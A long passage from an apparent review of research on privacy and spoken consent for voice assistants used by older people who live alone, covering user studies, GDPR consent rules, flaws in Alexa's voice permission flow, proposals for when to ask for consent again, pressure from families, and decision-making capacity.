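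Many participants would use the device only if they had control. They made keys, a wrist cuff with a double authentication button, and glasses that hide the wearer from the system. One man wanted to know what information went to his doctor, nurse and social worker, what they did with it and how it changed his care. Another might not want his family to see everything he tells his doctor. A woman designed separate buttons for different types of information, so medical details would go to doctors and financial details to bankers. In New York, too, the right recipient depended on the type of information.

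They wanted help and company as well as privacy. A woman who used a wheelchair liked the idea of a device that would check whether she had changed her underwear, because it could help without shaming her. Others hoped for company or a way to give several doctors the same information.

In the survey on the last day, when at most 11 people were present, nine named privacy as the most important ethical issue. This is far more concern than the New York participants first expressed, but the workshop's format probably explains part of the difference. It began with an imaginary smart toilet that analyses its users' waste, which two people proposed smashing, and the organisers explicitly asked for harmful consequences. After four days on such questions, participants were likely to have privacy in mind.

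Participants were less protective of other people's privacy than of their own. They suggested an implant for homeless people, so the device wouldn't get lost, and a camera at the door to check whether a caregiver left with more cash than she brought. A designer who asks what would be good for "older people" may therefore hear proposals that the speaker would never accept at home. Relatives can also propose things for an older person that they wouldn't accept themselves.

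Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026), in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, held separate workshops for family caregivers and for older people who receive care, from January to April 2024. Only three of the nine participants took part as older people receiving care. They were aged 75 to 85, and their main caregivers were children or spouses, so some may not have lived alone. All participants had to be using voice assistants already or be interested in them, which excluded people who reject the idea.

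The three older participants doubted companies' promises not to share data, and one would never give an AI system her card number. One preferred a small device that could hear but not see, because she might not be dressed. Another wanted a "kill switch" in case the assistant went too far. They also asked for better explanations of how AI works, and one said that learning more about it would make her trust it. The researchers prompted participants to discuss privacy, trust and autonomy in the final session, so the specific worries are more informative than the fact that these topics came up, which is weak evidence of how much they matter to people day to day.

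Some of these wishes conflict. In *Navigating Privacy and Trust*, a short position paper based on earlier research, Larubbio, Grba and Freed (2025) point out that older people want assistants to learn their preferences and health experiences, which requires people to disclose more. Someone may reasonably want an assistant to remember a late husband's name, which means storing it, and also want strict limits on who can read it.

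### Larger surveys

Workshops and interviews with so few people can't show how common a view is. *Factors Affecting Universal Access to Smart Home Technologies Among Older Adults* (Yuan, Kamal Basha and Ng, 2026) reports a survey of 326 people aged 60 and over who lived alone in three Chinese cities in late 2024. It covered smart home devices that detect falls, raise alarms and monitor activity, not conversation, and 83% of respondents had never used one. On a scale from 1 to 5, privacy concern averaged 3.52, expected safety benefit 3.78 and intention to adopt the technology 3.14, which suggests that respondents were moderately worried about privacy and only slightly inclined to adopt.

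Respondents with more privacy concerns were less willing to adopt. With other factors held constant, one standard deviation more concern was associated with 0.28 standard deviations less intention to adopt. This association was about half as strong among people in poorer health (0.19) as among those in better health (0.37), and about a third as strong among those with strong support from their children (0.14) as among those with little (0.42). In open answers, respondents often wanted their children to oversee access to the data. Yuan and colleagues note that children can manage a device but cannot control what a company does with data that has left the home.

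A survey taken at a single moment can't show that poor health or support from children causes people to discount their worries. The researchers also recruited through neighbourhood committees, universities for older people and eldercare centres, so they missed the most isolated people. Chinese norms about children's duties to their parents may also make family support matter more than it would elsewhere.

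A survey in the United States dealt more directly with conversational assistants. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, had 80 people aged 65 to 80 talk to a health assistant over three days, and used modified Privacy Cards to ask how comfortable they were with various uses of their data. On a scale from 1 to 7, comfort averaged 5.50 for use by the assistant, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with care partners such as relatives or home aides. By type of information, it ranged from 5.89 for demographic details down to 4.90 for voice recordings and 4.59 for life stories told during reminiscence sessions, both of which an assistant meant to keep someone company collects in large amounts.

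Viranda and colleagues warn against concluding that older people trust AI more than their own families. They had told participants that only the research team could see the data, so sharing with "the assistant" did not mean sharing with a company that might use the data for advertising. Participants also rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, when they had more experience of it. This version of the cards counts the assistant as a recipient, an idea that Cuadra and colleagues treat as a misunderstanding. A question that named the company storing the data might well have produced a lower score. The sample was also unusual, in that over half the participants were married and 89% had already used assistants built on large language models.

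### What does "I don't care" mean?

The woman with the website told her New York interviewer, "I'm at a stage where I don't care." Yet she was the strictest of the five, approving of almost nothing except sending her health answers to her doctor. She even objected to the doctor seeing what time she had filled in the questionnaire, which a paper form would not show. Cuadra and colleagues also cite a comparison in which people aged 65 and over reported fewer privacy concerns about voice assistants than younger adults did. Such answers could express real indifference, resignation or a lack of knowledge, but a company could take them as permission.

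Some of the indifference may be real. Four of the five New Yorkers still accepted Amazon receiving their questions after the interviewer had explained who works there, and the averages in the American survey were all above the scale's midpoint. An 85-year-old can sensibly decide that a record of her weather questions matters little compared with her other problems. The card exercise may also create some of the concern it reveals, because sorting information under "appropriate" and "inappropriate" encourages people to find something inappropriate. If so, the woman's first answer may have been closer to how she feels on an ordinary day. But participants did not object to everything, and their reasons were specific to their own lives, like the dating site. The interview may have prompted them to think about the issue, but it is unlikely to have supplied those reasons.

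A resigned person has preferences but expects them to make no difference. Cuadra and colleagues report, without giving a count, that most of their participants felt resigned because privacy violations were overwhelming and reasonable protection was lacking. Another woman of 85 said she was afraid of Amazon because it was learning too much about her, but she kept using the device. Singh and Martin-Hammond heard doubts about company promises, which also fit this reading. Still, people can keep using a product they distrust because they consider the trade-off fair. A better test would be to give people a control that visibly works and see whether they use it, which none of these studies did.

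The evidence that people don't know enough is more direct. Someone who thinks of Amazon as a delivery firm, or believes that only the smart speaker hears her, can't have formed a view about a technician reading her transcripts. An older man in *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults* (2025) complained that people click through agreements without realising which rights they are giving up. He worried little about his online documents, but a good deal about a device that might be listening in his home. But better knowledge would not always increase concern. The 82-year-old woman objected to sending her doctor information because of a misunderstanding, and she no longer objected when she could send it in writing.

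All three explanations can apply to the same person, so they don't divide older people into three types. Lack of knowledge seems to explain a good part of the low concern in New York, since all five participants were unsure who could see their data. Resignation probably explains some of the rest. A sample of five is too small to show how much of the low concern is real indifference.

People who agree to use a device may still care about their privacy. In the Chinese survey, people in poorer health may have accepted a loss of privacy in return for safety, or illness may have left them with less energy to think about it. Yuan and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these two explanations. The woman who was afraid to unplug her Echo might have agreed to almost anything to keep it.

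For a developer, "May the company that makes this speaker keep a written copy of what you tell it about your health?" is a better question than "Are you worried about privacy?" because it specifies the recipient and the type of information. But nobody could answer such questions about every flow of information. Cuadra and colleagues' first draft of the deck had 12 recipients, 11 types of information and 11 conditions, or 1,452 combinations for each sender. Even the final deck tired people out. One participant called it "worse than going to school", and another needed a second call to finish.

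Cuadra and colleagues conclude that designers should study what people expect and make the product behave that way by default, instead of asking users to specify everything. In their table, all five participants agreed about the health answers, so a product could send those to the doctor who requested them and keep them from the manufacturer's staff without a long interview. The participants disagreed about the times of use, so it makes more sense to ask each person about those. A developer would need to survey many more people who live alone, and explain clearly who would receive the information, to learn which expectations are common enough to serve as defaults.

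## How can an assistant ask for consent by voice, and when should it ask again?

An assistant has to ask for consent where people's wishes differ, and on a speaker without a screen it has to ask aloud. The listener can't skim a spoken question, reread it, or keep it to show a friend before answering. European law still sets the same conditions for spoken consent as for a signature on a form.

### What counts as consent

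The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Suppose a home care organisation wants to send a woman's daughter a weekly message about how well her mother has been sleeping. The mother consents freely if she can refuse without pressure and without losing something unrelated, such as her medicine reminders. Her consent is specific if she agrees to this message rather than to "sharing with family and partners" in general. To be informed, she must know at least which organisation is the controller and what it wants the data for. To consent unambiguously, she must say or do something that clearly means yes, so silence doesn't count.

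Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and before she agrees, the controller must tell her that she has the right to withdraw. If she withdraws, the messages must stop, but those already sent remain lawful.

Information about someone's sleep may well count as health data, which is subject to stricter rules. The controller then needs explicit consent, meaning an express statement, unless an exception applies, such as treatment by health professionals. The European Data Protection Board, in which national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, says in its Guidelines 05/2020 on consent that a spoken statement can be explicit enough, but warns that the controller may find it hard to prove afterwards. The controller would also find it difficult to defend a mumbled "fine" at the end of a long explanation.

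There are six legal grounds for using personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or another party. An assistant that reminds a woman to put the bins out has to store the collection day, and a contract would normally cover that. Asking "May I store this?" would suggest a choice she doesn't have, because the reminder can't work without the collection day. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, quote the UK's data protection regulator, which calls a request for consent "misleading and inherently unfair" if the organisation would use the data anyway. A developer can therefore start by removing every request for consent to data use that would go ahead even if the person said no.

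### How Alexa asked

In 2021 Amazon introduced a way for Alexa to ask for permission in the middle of a conversation. Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, examined Amazon's own example, a taxi app called Ride Hailer. (Alexa's apps, most of which come from other companies, are called skills.)

A user asks Alexa to open Ride Hailer, and the app asks where she would like to go. She says the Space Needle. The app explains that it needs her name, location and mobile number to find a ride. Alexa's own system then asks whether she permits Ride Hailer to have these details, and tells her to answer "I approve" or "no". She approves. The app offers a car in ten minutes for fifteen dollars, and she books it.

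Seymour and colleagues found four faults in this exchange, though it sounds smooth. The first is time pressure, because Alexa prompted again after eight seconds without an answer, which teaches people to reply quickly. The question also came late, when the user had already opened the app and named her destination. Since a "no" would probably end the conversation, many people might agree just to avoid starting again with another app.

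The request also contained too little information. It took about twenty seconds, yet Alexa's system named only the app and the data requested. It didn't identify the developer, and the explanation of what the data were for was left to the app and might be inaccurate. The user couldn't tell whether she was giving access to her own details or to those on the Amazon account. If an older woman's son set up the speaker, the details on the account may be his.

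People could grant Alexa permissions by voice, but there was no voice command for revoking them, and Alexa didn't mention that permissions could be revoked. In Alexa's phone app, people grant permissions on a page that lists them all, so they can see where to revoke them later. Someone with a speaker but no smartphone could therefore give consent but had no obvious way to withdraw it.

Finally, the taxi app and Alexa's own system spoke in the same voice. A user could easily mistake the app's explanation for Amazon's, and a dishonest app could imitate the entire consent question. People already have trouble working out who receives their data, and using the same voice for Alexa and its apps makes this harder.

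Seymour and colleagues (2023) also point out that the device may not identify who has answered. Amazon offers voice profiles to recognise individuals, but earlier research found high error rates. A home care worker who wants to get on with the washing-up could say "I approve" on her client's behalf, and the device would record it as valid consent.

The 2022 paper analyses a design without testing it on users, so it can't show how many people the eight-second limit rushed. Most of the faults are still clear from the dialogue, and a developer can easily fix some of them by removing the time limit, explaining how to withdraw consent, and accepting a spoken withdrawal. Seymour and colleagues also suggest asking before a task begins, because research on smartphones has found that people grant more permissions when the request interrupts them. For an older person, this might mean asking at a quiet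 moment a few days after the speaker arrives, once she has some idea of what it does.

### What eight experts wanted

The same researchers then ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous comments and can revise their answers. Eight experts from universities, industry and public policy rated 41 statements about spoken consent, drawn from the GDPR, earlier research and research ethics guidelines. They gave each statement three scores from 1 to 5, for its relevance, how easily a company could act on it, and how usable the result would be.

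Seven statements had a median of at least 4.5 on all three scores, with reasonable agreement between the experts. Three are about the consent request, which should explain how to withdraw, mention any tracking of the user on the platform or elsewhere on the internet, and sound clearly different from the apps, for example by using another voice. Two are about what the user says. She should have to give a clear affirmative statement to consent, and she should be able to revoke access later with a spoken command. The last two are about the platform, which should require every app that uses spoken consent to publish a privacy policy, and should regularly check that the links to these policies work.

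The experts mostly left these seven without comment, presumably because they found them obvious. They argued far more about how much the assistant should say aloud. They all agreed that the purpose of the data is relevant, but not on whether users need to hear it every time. One doubted that the controller's name would mean much to people and suggested saying who will have access to the data. Another pointed out that the companies involved may not have settled which of them is the controller. The policy officer thought a written policy could usually give the details, except where an app collects sensitive data. An assistant that asks about pain and sleep would be such an exception, so it will probably have to say more than a taxi app does.

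The panel also liked the idea of letting users ask questions before they decide, but worried that an assistant would answer them inaccurately. Large language models have since made such conversations much easier to build, but a fluent, wrong answer about who receives the data would still leave the person misinformed. Developers would do better to use answers that someone has checked for the questions users are likely to ask.

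Seymour and colleagues make six recommendations of their own, some of which would require changes to the platforms or the law:

- Distinguish data that an app collects by consent from data it collects on other legal grounds.
- Make clear at the start when someone can't use the service without sharing data.
- Reduce the number of decisions, for example by using social norms as defaults.
- Give third parties, such as consumer organisations, more scope to consent on a user's behalf.
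- Provide spoken commands for withdrawing consent.
- Hold platforms accountable for the apps they host.

Defaults and general rules can conflict with the requirement that consent be specific. The experts were enthusiastic about letting people set general rules for sharing, but a blanket "yes" covers purposes and recipients that nobody can name yet. A woman couldn't validly consent in advance to "whatever my family needs", for example. A blanket refusal avoids this problem, so she could tell her assistant once, "Never give my information to advertisers," and it would never have to ask her about advertising again.

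Eight experts identified the requirements, but none took part as an older user, and their judgments can't show how users will respond. Seymour and colleagues also note that panel members with a background in compliance tended to oppose statements that the law didn't already support.

### What users preferred

Ordinary users seem to disagree with the experts on one of the seven requirements. For *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 21 Alexa users in the United States. About half didn't know that some of the apps they used came from other companies. Most wanted a warning before an app asked for personal information, and several suggested giving it in a different voice.

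The researchers then made 20 versions of such a warning and showed videos of them to 160 people, each of whom rated five. In the videos, a to-do list app asked for either a phone number, which it needed to send reminders, or a home address, which it didn't need. The warnings differed in whether they came before or after the request, whether they waited for permission, whether they also appeared on a phone, and whether they used Alexa's voice or another one.

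The voice used for the warning mattered most, and people preferred Alexa's usual voice. When the app asked for a phone number, a warning in Alexa's voice that came before the request and didn't wait for an answer averaged 4.03 out of 5, while the same warning in a different voice averaged 2.62. People also preferred warnings that came before the request to those that came after it. Whether the warning waited for an answer made no clear difference overall, but when the app asked for a home address it didn't need, the highest-rated warning was one that waited (3.93).

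The warning that scored 4.03 announced that the app was about to request some information, and then the app carried on without waiting for permission, so it wouldn't be a way of obtaining consent. That may be enough when the legal ground is a contract, but an assistant that needs consent has to wait for it. Waiting didn't seem to annoy people. In both situations, they rated a warning in Alexa's voice that waited for permission as the least inconvenient.

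The dispute over voices is harder to settle, because the experts and the users were judging different things. The experts wanted a safeguard against confusion about who is speaking, while the users rated how much they would like a warning. Nobody tested whether the users could tell who had given it. People could well dislike a second voice even if it would protect them. Seymour and colleagues also warned that listeners might mistake a second voice for a second assistant, a bad result for someone already unsure who is speaking through the device. A short tone that only the platform can play, followed by the name of the organisation that is asking, might give the same protection with less confusion. The problem largely disappears on a device with no outside apps.

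Only one of the 21 people in the interviews was 65 or older. In the video study, 11 of the 160 were between 55 and 64, and none were older. Watching a video is also easier than answering a speaker. The warnings lengthened a 38-second conversation to 54 seconds on average, which might irritate people more at home.

### Does speech itself change the answer?

A spoken request might make people more likely to agree, because a friendly voice is harder to refuse than a form, or it might make them more wary. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, tested this with 343 people in the UK, whose average age was 41.5. Each person read or heard one request from an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to accept it.

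The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. For a fitness app, the mildest was for the person's fitness goals and gender, which would be shared with nobody and deleted after the conversation. The middle one was for the person's weight, which would be shared with other European companies and kept for six months. The most intrusive was for a medical history, which would be shared worldwide and kept for ten years.

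People were less willing to accept more intrusive requests whether they read or heard them, so a short spoken request can convey differences in intrusiveness. At the middle of the three levels of intrusiveness, people who heard the request were less willing to accept it than people who read it, but the researchers found no reliable difference at the other two levels. Some people who heard the more intrusive requests wanted the text in writing or a link to more information.

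More worryingly, some people asked how long the app would keep their data even though the request had just said that the app would delete everything after the conversation. This happened with both written and spoken requests. A controller therefore can't assume that someone has understood a request, however clear, just because the assistant read out every sentence.

In a second experiment, 594 people with an average age of 44.5 heard a request that ended "Please choose Decline or Accept". For some, the researchers sped up "Accept" by 20%, and for others they sped up "Decline". Both changes seemed to nudge people towards accepting. At the middle level of intrusiveness, 40% accepted the unaltered version, 44% the one with a faster "Decline", and 56% the one with a faster "Accept". The researchers had expected people to favour the slower word, because it would stand out more.

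This evidence is weak. The differences weren't statistically significant at any single level of intrusiveness, and the overall effect appeared only after the researchers combined the two altered versions, which wasn't what they had predicted. People also answered by clicking a button, could replay the recording and had no time limit. But a developer can easily make the assistant say "yes" and "no" at the same speed and volume, and there's no good reason to do otherwise.

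### What people mind most

The requests so far have concerned the person who uses the device, but *More than just informed* (Chiang, Khan and colleagues, 2024) studied bystanders. Its sample is the only one here with many older adults, as 126 of the 360 Americans surveyed were 55 or over. Participants read short stories about people who come across somebody else's device. In one, a plumber spends an hour repairing a dishwasher near a smart speaker that records sound. Participants rated how acceptable the data collection was from 1 to 7, then rated the same story again after learning that something was missing from the consent, such as the plumber being able to delete the recordings.

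The researchers removed one of six elements each time: that consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic, specific, or not burdensome to refuse. The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67. Removing any of the elements lowered ratings, and pressuring the person lowered them most. But in 58% of cases the rating didn't change, partly because some people had assumed from the start that nobody had asked the plumber properly. That assumption could also have made information seem less important than it is.

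These results suggest that people care at least as much about whether someone was free to refuse as about the wording of the request, where designers tend to put most of their effort. People also held the device's owner most responsible for obtaining consent. An older woman living alone may be the owner, and she would then have to explain the speaker to every plumber and home care worker. An assistant could help by giving her a short introduction to play to visitors.

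None of these studies specifically recruited older people or people who live alone, so their results are a starting point for testing with these groups. An older listener may need more time or miss the end of a sentence, and that alone could make a design fail even if it worked well for people in their forties.

### When should it ask again?

Periodic consent means asking again, at intervals or after a change, whether the person still agrees. The requirements for Welzijn.AI include it but do not set how often to ask.

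The GDPR doesn't set an expiry date for consent. According to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, how long consent lasts depends on the context, what the person originally agreed to, and what she expects. If the use of the data changes considerably, the old consent is no longer valid and the controller has to obtain a new one. The Board also recommends refreshing consent "at appropriate intervals" as good practice, but it doesn't say how long these should be.

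Researchers have mixed views on renewing consent. In 2022, Seymour and colleagues suggested that assistants check in with people in the weeks and months after they first agree, to make consent ongoing. A year later, the experts in their Delphi study were unenthusiastic about renewing consent at regular intervals. One predicted "customer fatigue / habituation / lack of attention", and another thought asking once should be enough. The study's list of statements also included one about renewing consent when an app gains a new function. It wasn't among the top seven, but the experts' published comments don't include similar complaints about it.

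Users also disagree about how often they want a warning. Of Sabir and colleagues' 160 participants, 63 wanted one only the first time they used an app, 60 whenever an app requested personal information, and 31 occasionally. One person in the earlier interviews compared frequent warnings to terms and conditions, where "we just click next next next".

There is little direct evidence on whether people tire of spoken consent requests. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research showing that people paid less attention to other kinds of prompts, and accepted them more often, as they got used to them. They expect the same to happen with voice once the novelty wears off, but their own participants heard only one request each. Friedman and colleagues saw people answer cookie requests by rote. Nobody in the studies described here asked older people the same spoken question month after month, so it is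 unknown when they would stop listening.

### Intervals or changes?

If the assistant asks again only after a change, the question is rare and concerns something new, and the answer makes a difference. But this relies on the company to notice the change and admit that it matters. A series of small updates could turn a weekly line about sleep into a detailed health report without any single step seeming important.

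Developers can guard against this by storing the exact words the person agreed to and checking before each update whether they will still be true. If the assistant promised that Anna would get one line and a new version sends her a paragraph, it has to ask again. A tester can run this check without judging what "considerable" means.

An assistant that asks for consent again only when the product changes will also miss changes in the person's life. A woman may have fallen out with the daughter who gets her messages, or may have forgotten that the messages exist. Her reasons for agreeing are then gone, even though the software hasn't changed. Reviewing consent at fixed intervals can catch this, but many of those conversations will involve nothing to decide.

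The two approaches work best together, as in this scheme:

| What has happened | Example | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| A new purpose | The maker wants to use her recordings to improve its speech recognition | Asks before the new use begins |
| A new recipient | A neighbour would get the message about her sleep as well | Asks before the neighbour gets anything |
| A new feature that infers something about her | The system would estimate her mood from her voice | Asks before switching it on |
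| A routine update | The maker fixes a fault in the alarm clock | Doesn't ask |
| Three months have passed | Her daughter still gets the message | Mentions it in a short review |
| She has said no | The maker would still like her recordings | Doesn't ask again unless the proposal changes |

The last row prevents an abuse of periodic consent. Reviews should cover the permissions a person has given and not reopen her refusals. If a company keeps asking people who refuse, but never asks those who accept whether they still agree, the number who agree can only go up. One person Sabir and colleagues interviewed asked for a similar limit that would apply after several refusals.

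### How many questions is that?

Suppose a woman has given six permissions. If the assistant asks about each one every month, she has to answer 6 × 12 = 72 questions a year. If it holds one review each quarter and asks once about each of three changes during the year, she has to answer 4 + 3 = 7.

The lower figure holds only if each review is a single question. If the assistant asked about each of the six permissions separately, the reviews alone would produce 24 questions, and the total would be 27. A single question is defensible because her earlier consent still stands, and the assistant only reminds her of it and offers to change it. It might say, "Anna still hears how you slept, and the nurse still gets your answers about pain. Shall I leave things as they are, or would you like to change something?" With six permissions the list would be longer, and a printed copy would help.

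The difference in time is small. At twenty seconds each, about as long as Alexa's taxi request, 72 questions take 24 minutes a year. The bigger problem is that nearly all of them would have the same answer, so after a few months she might well say yes before the assistant had finished speaking, even when the question was new. No study shows that three months is the right interval, but a developer could reasonably start there and adjust it after watching how people respond.

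### A sample request

Here is how an assistant might put the question about sleep. The care organisation, Northside, is invented.

> "I have a question from Northside Home Care about your health information. There is no hurry. May I tell your daughter Anna once a week how well you slept? I would work this out from what you tell me. Anna would get one line, such as 'slept badly on three nights', not your own words. Northside would delete each line after three months. If you say no, everything else stays the same. If you say yes, you can end it at any time by saying 'stop telling Anna'. Would you like me to tell Anna, yes or no?"

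Leschanowsky and colleagues cite research that puts the best pace for remembering speech at about 180 words a minute. At that pace, the 99-word request takes 33 seconds. That's long for a spoken request, but it covers the controller, the purpose, the recipient, the type of information, how long Northside keeps it, what happens after a refusal, and how to withdraw. A developer who wants a shorter version should decide which of these the person can do without. She should also get the same wording on paper, so that she can reread it or show it to somebody she trusts.

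| Her answer | What the assistant replies | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | "So once a week I tell Anna how you slept. Is that right?" | Starts only after a second yes, and stores the wording, her answers and the date |
| "No" | "All right. I won't tell Anna, and nothing else changes." | Records the refusal and doesn't repeat the question |
| Silence | After half a minute: "I'll leave it for now. Anna won't hear anything." | Sends nothing, tries once more on another day, and then leaves it to the letter |
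| "I don't know" | "That's fine. I won't tell Anna for now. Shall I explain it another way, or would you like to think about it?" | Sends nothing, and lets her bring it up again when she wants |

The second yes gives Northside the express statement it needs for health data. It also protects her against mistakes by the speech recognition software, which can get short answers badly wrong, as the Welzijn.AI recordings showed. An Alexa user interviewed by Sabir and colleagues worried that a device might hear his "no" as a "yes". A "no" doesn't need the same confirmation, since asking "Are you sure?" only after a refusal would pressure her to change her mind.

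If Anna's mother doesn't answer a request for something new, she hasn't agreed and nothing starts, but if she doesn't answer a review, her earlier consent is still valid. Stopping the messages automatically because she didn't hear the question over the radio could alarm Anna or deprive her mother of help she was counting on. It seems better to leave things as they are, try again a few days later, and then have someone from Northside phone her. For more intrusive uses, such as sharing full transcripts, the original request could include an end date, so that the sharing stops unless she renews it.

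"I don't know" is the hardest answer to interpret. The user may not have understood, may want to talk it over with a friend, or may be refusing politely. The assistant shouldn't keep asking to find out which, or pass the question to Anna, who has an interest in the answer. If the user still seems lost after a simpler explanation, someone at Northside should talk to her, because she may be having trouble with the decision itself and not just the wording.

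## What if the person is not free to refuse, or can no longer decide?

A clearly worded request for consent can still get a yes that means very little. A woman may agree because she dreads an argument with her daughter, or forget by the evening that anyone asked. Clear wording won't ease her fear of an argument and helps only a little if she forgets, so the organisation behind the device has to do more than ask for consent.

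### Pressure from people who mean well

In *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, the social work researcher Clara Berridge (2024) lists what families do when nobody helps them decide about monitoring. Some persuade or moralise, while others issue ultimatums, bypass the older person, or hide the device. Most of them are worried rather than malicious. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* calls it "benevolent coercion" when caregivers nudge someone into using technology that makes her uncomfortable.

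Parents and their adult children often disagree about monitoring. For *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree*, Berridge (2019) interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels, a meal delivery service, and ten of their adult children. The children liked location tracking, home sensors and webcams more than their mothers did, and underestimated how well their mothers understood the devices. But in *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, many children without siblings who were caring for parents from afar thought a parent's wishes should come before other considerations, such as health. They were imagining how their parents would react, though, and might find it harder to put those wishes first after a parent had fallen.

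Ultimatums are harder to judge. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) describes families who monitor a relative as a condition of letting her stay at home, often alone. Suppose Anna tells her mother that she must accept the speaker or move to a nursing home. If her mother can't manage without monitoring, Anna is describing a hard choice, which her mother may still make freely. If her mother was managing well when Anna discovered the speaker, Anna is penalizing an ordinary refusal. It helps to ask whether refusing would leave the mother worse off than if nobody had offered the device. Anna is badly placed to answer that, so someone else should check whether other arrangements would work.

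A care service can put pressure on people without anyone intending it. If a municipality replaces a weekly visit with an assistant, a woman who turns down the assistant is left with neither. In the United States, Medicaid, a public health programme for people on low incomes, already pays for some remote monitoring in home care. The manager of one state's programme told Berridge that it matters whether the person knows about the monitoring, and whether their representative thinks only about safety.

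In *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies*, a two-round Delphi study, Berridge, Demiris and Kaye (2021) asked 21 specialists in ageing and technology from the United States and Canada about such risks. Fifteen were mainly academics and five worked in industry. One suggestion was to keep enrolment separate from health care and insurance benefits, so that the data would belong to the person or her family. This would also make refusing easier, because nobody would have to accept a microphone to keep her home care.

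The device can also be a source of pressure, as with the New Yorker who was afraid to unplug her Echo. If the same assistant keeps a woman company and reports on her, she may accept the reports so that she doesn't lose the conversations. A developer can avoid this by letting the conversations continue unchanged whatever she decides about the reports.

### What makes a refusal real?

A woman can refuse freely if she can get the help she needs in another way, loses nothing else, and can answer without the people who want a yes listening in. An organisation can check all of this:

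| Condition | What it might look like | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent service without the device | Someone from Northside phones every morning | Have a test client refuse the device, and see whether the calls come and how soon |
| No penalty | The same visits, price and place in the queue | After three months, compare the care of people who refused with that of people who accepted |
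| A private moment to answer | A nurse asks while Anna is out, and her mother can phone later to change her answer | Ask a sample of clients who was in the room when they decided |

The first condition is the most expensive to meet, because a daily phone call costs more than software. Some buyers may be tempted to offer a leaflet instead, which is not an adequate alternative.

A refusal also has to stay private after the conversation ends. If Anna's app displays "declined by user", her mother will have to defend her decision to Anna. The app could show only that the feature isn't in use and let her mother decide whether to explain.

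A lack of complaints is weak evidence that people accept being monitored. Berridge reports an informal survey of people in Washington State who investigate the abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. Of the 41 who answered a question about their concerns, 25 had been unsure whether someone had consented to, or even been consulted about, a monitoring device in her living space. Only one reported a person who had said she was uncomfortable with a device or didn't want it. Some people may have been content, but others may not have known about the device or may have seen no point in objecting.

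The experts in the 2021 study also wanted people to have repeated chances to try a technology, decline it and try again. Older people seem to agree. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed 825 American adults with an average age of 64, and 84% rated a trial before deciding as very or extremely important. The sample was 96% white and unusually well educated. But a trial can also put pressure on someone to keep a speaker, because sending it back takes effort. Northside could collect the speaker at the end of the trial unless the woman asks to keep it.

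### Capacity for one decision at one time

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, a study in prisons, describes the two-stage legal test used in England and Wales. The assessor first asks whether the person can understand the information, retain it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. If the person can't, the assessor asks whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the reason. Anna's mother would have to understand that Anna will get a weekly line about her mother's sleep, but the law would only require her to remember this long enough to decide whether she likes the idea.

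Another widely used test, by the American researchers Appelbaum and Grisso, assesses understanding, appreciation (seeing that the information applies to oneself), rationality and communicating a choice. A woman who lacks appreciation might correctly explain that the speaker reports poor sleep but believe that it reports on somebody else. *Ethics Guideline Development for Neuroscience Research involving Patients with Mental Illness*, on Japanese guidelines that use this test, sets a higher standard of capacity for joining research than for accepting medical care, because research doesn't always benefit the participant. By the same reasoning, Northside should want clearer signs of capacity before the speaker's maker may use her recordings than before the assistant starts reminding her about bin day.

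A diagnosis of dementia therefore doesn't by itself mean that a person can't decide. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for organising care, ties capacity to a specific decision and time. Anna's mother may be muddled during an infection but able to decide two weeks later. A client's file should therefore record who assessed the person's capacity, when, and for which decision, rather than have a single box marked "lacks capacity".

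In *Inclusion of Older Adults in the Research and Design of Digital Technology*, Mannheim, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) offer researchers and designers guidelines on consent and re-consent. They warn against relying on test scores, because some people who score poorly can still show adequate understanding if someone takes more time or explains in another way. Even hinting at mental decline often lowers scores. They recommend simpler language, a quiet place, a time that suits the person, and a way to withdraw. They also recommend corrective feedback, in which the person explains the proposal in her own words, hears what she got wrong, and tries again. This is an opinion paper, and much of its advice concerns consent to research, but most of these steps need few resources.

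An assistant can help people decide by explaining things the same way each time. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* suggests that stable phrasing, few choices and enough time to respond can matter more than fluent conversation. Large language models tend to vary their phrasing, so developers should set the wording of consent questions in advance. A trained person should judge capacity, because they can notice other causes of apparent confusion, such as a hearing aid that is switched off.

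### Helping her decide again

Suppose Anna's mother agreed in January to the weekly line about her sleep. In June, she asks the home care worker what the thing on the sideboard is.

A person's consent doesn't lapse just because she has forgotten giving it. But she can't withdraw from an arrangement she doesn't know about, and being able to withdraw was part of what made her consent acceptable. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* quotes a warning that people who forget why they agreed to monitoring may become anxious about being watched, and disable or destroy the equipment.

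Northside could pause the messages for a few days, keep the medicine reminders running, and tell Anna about the pause. A nurse could then try supported decision-making, which means giving a person the help she needs to make the decision herself. The nurse might come in the morning, when Anna's mother is most alert, put the speaker on the table, read out one of the messages and ask what she would like. If she can follow the explanation, her answer replaces the decision from January.

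She may have forgotten it again by July. A card beside the speaker could remind her what it does and whom to phone if she wants it to stop. Most people in her position would probably welcome this. Of 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease in a study that Berridge reports, 27 wanted to know if a technology was monitoring them. Twenty-one wanted to be asked again in case their feelings had changed, five did not, and three were unsure. In January, Northside could also ask her whether she wants to be asked again.

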